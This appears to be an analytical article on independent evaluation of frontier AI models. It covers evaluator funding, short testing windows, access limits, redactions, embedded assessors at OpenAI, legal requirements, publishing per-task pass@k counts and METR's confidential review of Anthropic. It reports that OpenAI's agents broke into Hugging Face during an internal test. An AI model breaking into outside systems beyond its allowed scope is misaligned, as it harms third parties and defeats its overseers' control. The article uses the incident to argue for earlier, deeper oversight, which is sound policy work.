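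Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it is testing. The plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, start the fund. That could work if someone else chose the evaluators, since a developer that picks its own evaluator has influence over it even when the money comes from elsewhere.

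Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but they can be even less open. Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the US government has a secret framework for deciding which leading models companies can release. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records and then sued for them. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly".

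### Too little time and access

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four business days, or six calendar days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

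A short deadline limits what an evaluator can rule out. Suppose each attempt at a long hacking task takes eight hours and the evaluator can run ten at once, or 30 a day. Six days allow 180 attempts. If they all fail, the one-sided 95% upper limit for pass@10 is about 0.15. Twenty business days, or 28 calendar days, allow 840 attempts, and if those all fail, the limit is about 0.035. These figures cover only one task and assume no time is spent building the test or fixing its software.

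The result also depends on the evaluator's type of access. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* says that independent auditors can typically use a model only through its public interface, without seeing the training data or code. They can make many attempts this way, but the developer's safeguards may block the dangerous ones. The resulting pass@k describes the protected product and could be far lower than the same model would achieve for someone who stole a copy and removed the safeguards. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* says more generally that an evaluator's access shapes the whole method.

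Testing just before release can also come too late. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research now does embedded evaluations, so it stands to gain from the argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it.

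More access doesn't guarantee better evidence, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make evaluators' new access produce useful results. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for example, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as much worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

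### Control over what appears

OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September 2026. Under these principles, developers would get time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and could ask for redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense if the report describes a safeguard bypass that still works. But a fix can change the success probability that the assessor measured, so the report should give both the original result and the result of a new test on the fixed system.

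A developer or evaluator can also mislead readers by publishing only some results. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts at a dangerous task, and five outside teams each make 20 attempts. Each team has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, so there is an 89% chance that at least one team sees none. A developer that can choose which report to mention could then quote only that team's score of zero.

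Evaluators can bias the published results in the other direction. If the teams published only when they saw at least one success, their published success rates would average 7.8% instead of 5%. Both problems go away if each team commits, before it knows the result, to publishing it even if the model fails every attempt.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI has some of this protection. Apollo's team will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

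The terms are stricter for anything that employees say. Apollo Research can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal, which would tell readers that something was missing but not whether it was important.

### How far OpenAI's embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic promised in September 2026 to have embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company, with "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for cooling-off periods, resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

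The access is deeper than outside evaluators usually get. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will see saved versions of the model and records of how it behaved, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits.

But assessors don't have the same access as employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. Mother Jones, whose parent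 company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessor's team, and that OpenAI describes METR's assessment as narrower than the one METR had proposed.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since few employees need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

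Goodfire's role is the least like an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, so the company may be less eager to please OpenAI than its role suggests.

Whether these assessments check pass@k estimates depends on their subject as much as on the assessors' access. They focus on whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work, so an assessor could spend months inside OpenAI without recomputing any estimate of hacking ability.

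### What the law requires

Outside evaluation is still mostly voluntary:

| Rule or promise | Is outside evaluation binding? | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | No | Anthropic has announced Accenture, and OpenAI has announced four assessors |
| White House accord | No | Executives of six companies signed it in September |
| EU AI Act | No, although other parts of the law are binding | In force |
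| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Only as a commitment by developers that choose to sign | Published in 2025 |

In the White House accord, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That wording doesn't specify who chooses the auditor or what the auditor may publish. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

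NPR reported shortly after the signing that no law required third-party evaluations, and that the EU's AI Act only recommends them. But developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when they can't find a qualified one.

State lawmakers have also taken up the subject, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405. The 2025 version of the California bill would have AI auditors enrol on a public state register. This would help people identify auditors, but it wouldn't by itself make developers hire one.

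Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that only legal mandates would change the balance of power, because companies can now almost dictate terms to evaluators. A mandate would have to specify how extensive the evaluation must be. Otherwise, a developer could comply by giving a friendly firm four days to do the evaluation.

None of this settles how much statistical evidence is enough. OpenAI's principles come closest. As Constantin describes them, a "safety claim" is a specific assertion that evidence can test, and it should include its assumptions and limits. A "safety case" combines such claims into an argument and should also include its uncertainties. "This model's average pass@10 on hacking tasks of this kind is below 20%" would be a safety claim, but the principles as described set no minimum number of attempts or confidence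 level for supporting it.

### Standards from evaluators and developers

The 20-day figure that SecureBio cited comes from AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. AEF-1 also includes questions for evaluators about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. It couldn't force OpenAI to give SecureBio more time, but it gave SecureBio a reason to publish the shortfall and gave readers a figure to compare with the time SecureBio had. Evaluators could also state in the same disclosure how many attempts they planned and how many they ran.

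The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI staff, has more ambitious plans. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a paper by Brundage and colleagues with eight principles for audits, including independence, rigour, access to information and continuous monitoring. AVERI also proposes four assurance levels, from an audit of limited duration up to continuous checking that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditors. With labels like these, a reader could tell a four-day test from a year of monitoring, which isn't possible from the phrase "independently evaluated" alone.

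Developers' own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, bring in different methods and add expertise. It recommends them "where appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of discretion. AVERI's principles would leave less, but they take effect only if developers or governments adopt them.

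### Should developers have to publish per-task counts?

Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now". A requirement to publish per-task counts would improve transparency with little effort, because outsiders could check the calculations without trusting the developer or an evaluator it chose. The main objections are that publication could reveal dangerous information, test content or commercial secrets.

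Counts for numbered tasks don't reveal what the tasks are, but a descriptive label, such as the name of an unpatched program, could be dangerous, so developers would need to use neutral labels. The Canadian AI Safety Institute takes a similar position, according to AISI's summary. It favours maximum transparency but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of how to get past safeguards. It also wants to keep such material out of training data, where it would spoil future tests.

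Even with neutral labels, counts could help a developer score higher on a private test without improving the model's ability. If an evaluator publishes new counts for every version, the developer can see which hidden tasks each version solves and choose the version that does best. That version's score is then too high for the same reason that the best score from several prompts is too high. An evaluator can limit this by publishing the counts only after the developer has chosen which version to release.

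Developers could meet both concerns by publishing only how many tasks had no successes, how many had one, and so on. If every task has the same number of attempts, readers can calculate the average pass@k and pass^k from these counts. If the tasks are also independent, readers can calculate an interval for the wider class. They can't make a paired comparison of two models, because they can't match the tasks, or calculate a clustered standard error, because they can't see which tasks are related.

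Commercial secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold counts for unreleased models than for released ones. Once a model is on sale, competitors can run their own tests, so counts from public benchmarks reveal little. Counts for an unreleased model could show competitors how fast a developer is improving and which methods might be working. A rule could therefore require developers to publish counts when they release a model or publicly use a result to argue that it is safe, and allow confidential review before then.

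Even a good rule requiring developers to publish counts wouldn't reveal scoring mistakes or cheating, and a developer that dislikes the rule could run fewer tests. The rule would also have to cover the test plan and any attempts the developer dropped.

### Confidential review with a public statement

Between August and October 2026, METR conducted a confidential review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Confidential reviews like this can draw on evidence that isn't public, but readers must take much of the result on trust.

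METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that earlier growth may have been unusually slow. A confidence interval calculated from the benchmark scores wouldn't account for either problem.

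Outsiders can't fully check the result. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that nobody outside the company could test. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Infobae, METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

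Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This is a serious argument for hiding research methods, but a weaker one for hiding the number of successes on a hacking test, because developers couldn't learn from that number how to build a better model.

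Confidential reviewers can still disagree with the developer in public. During the same project, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, with access to a private version, and Anthropic could redact confidential details from the review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it disagrees with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold, which it says those models had plausibly already crossed.

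The same approach would suit a pass@k claim about dangerous tasks. A reviewer could examine the test plan, the per-task counts and the transcripts in private. It could then publish whether it had reproduced the estimate and the interval, what it had requested but not received, and whether any redaction could change the conclusion. If the data are too sensitive to publish, a second reviewer whom the developer didn't choose could repeat the calculation. That would take little work compared with rerunning the tests, and readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's judgement.
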